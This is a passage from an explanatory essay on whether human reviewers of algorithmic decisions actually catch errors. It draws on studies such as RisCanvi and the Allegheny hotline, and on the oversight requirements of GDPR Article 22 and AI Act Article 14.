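Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Most research suggests that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, so Green concludes that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them. This creates "a false sense of security" and lets agencies and software companies shift the blame for mistakes onto the junior staff who approve the decisions.

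Langer, Baum and Laux make a similar argument in their In-Mind article about the two hospitals. A doctor's approval may not make DocBot's diagnoses more accurate. The doctor may be unable to explain the diagnoses or have no authority to change them. Patients at BetterTogether could still believe that their doctor can do all of this, and trust DocBot more as a result.

Spain may offer an example of such review. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment and click one button to validate it or another to change it, without recording their own judgement. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions turn out to be true. This high agreement doesn't prove that staff are careless, because most assessments may be easy and correct, but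 it does suggest that they corrected few of the system's mistakes. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, such "ceremonial" review is likely when reviewers have too much to do or the AI's output is very fluent.

The warning applies only if people trust an AI more because it has a nominal reviewer. In the digital medical advice experiments, mentioning a doctor did not raise ratings, so it created no unwarranted trust. The risk is greater when people compare oversight with no oversight, as legislators do. In Waldman and Martin's study, for example, having an overseer made parole decisions seem much more legitimate, even though nothing indicated that the overseer had caught a mistake.

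### What else a reviewer can offer

Defenders of oversight can reply that accuracy is only one of its purposes. Langer, Baum and Laux themselves criticise the AI Act for focusing on preventing harm and neglecting other things a human can provide, such as explanations and a way to contest decisions. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, argues that people want humans involved so they can discuss a decision and hear it justified, not because humans calculate better.

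This reply answers the objection from accuracy but not the one about nominal reviewers. Clyde points out that content moderators work under strict instructions and time pressure, and see only the posts that the AI sends them. They have responsibility but little power, so they can offer users very little explanation or chance to appeal. If people trust a validated decision because they expect someone to listen to them, that trust is deserved only if someone will listen. Organisations can check this more easily than accuracy, by tracking how often people ask for a review, how long they wait and how often the decision changes.

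Some reviewers do catch errors at work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. The system sometimes displayed wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow those than the correct ones. Their decisions were real, whereas *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Unlike Sele and Chugunova's participants, the staff also had information that the score didn't take into account, such as what the caller had said.

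For their review to help, staff must be less likely to follow a wrong score than a correct one, but that isn't enough. If they were twice as likely to overrule a wrong score as a correct one, they would improve the results only if the tool was right less than two thirds of the time. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), a larger share of the cases that staff chose to investigate went on to receive services after the tool was introduced. That compares staff with and without the tool, so it is better evidence that the tool helped the staff than that the staff improved on the tool.

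Reviewers might also do better if they learned how their decisions turned out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. In those studies, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the others they did worse (g = −0.17). The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. No study had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

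If feedback matters, ambiguous cases are a problem, because later events show the right answer for only some of them. Reviewers of borderline cases, or of questions with no agreed standard, can become more confident with practice without getting better at judging them.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025.

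The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, since a decision with a human in it seems to fall outside the article. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that the human's involvement must be more than a token gesture and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, though Clyde complained in 2021 that there was no guidance on how to judge the quality of a review. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. So a bank employee who signs whatever the score suggests doesn't necessarily take the decision outside Article 22.

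Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so a system can comply even if no one has validated a particular output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

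The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A particular hospital or employer may therefore not have to comply by the original date.

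Neither article requires proof that reviewers improve decisions. Makers of high-risk systems must assess and document the oversight measures their systems need, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Similarly, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* observes that medical guidance consistently calls for human oversight but rarely explains how to tell whether the oversight is working. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a government agency to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and win public approval before using an algorithm.

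Organisations could collect much of that evidence by mixing outputs with known errors into their reviewers' ordinary work, as Biro and colleagues did in their simulation, and counting how many errors the reviewers fix and how many correct outputs they make wrong. This would work for prescriptions with a dangerous interaction or letters that cite a nonexistent rule. It wouldn't work for cases where informed people disagree, because nobody could say which outputs were wrong.
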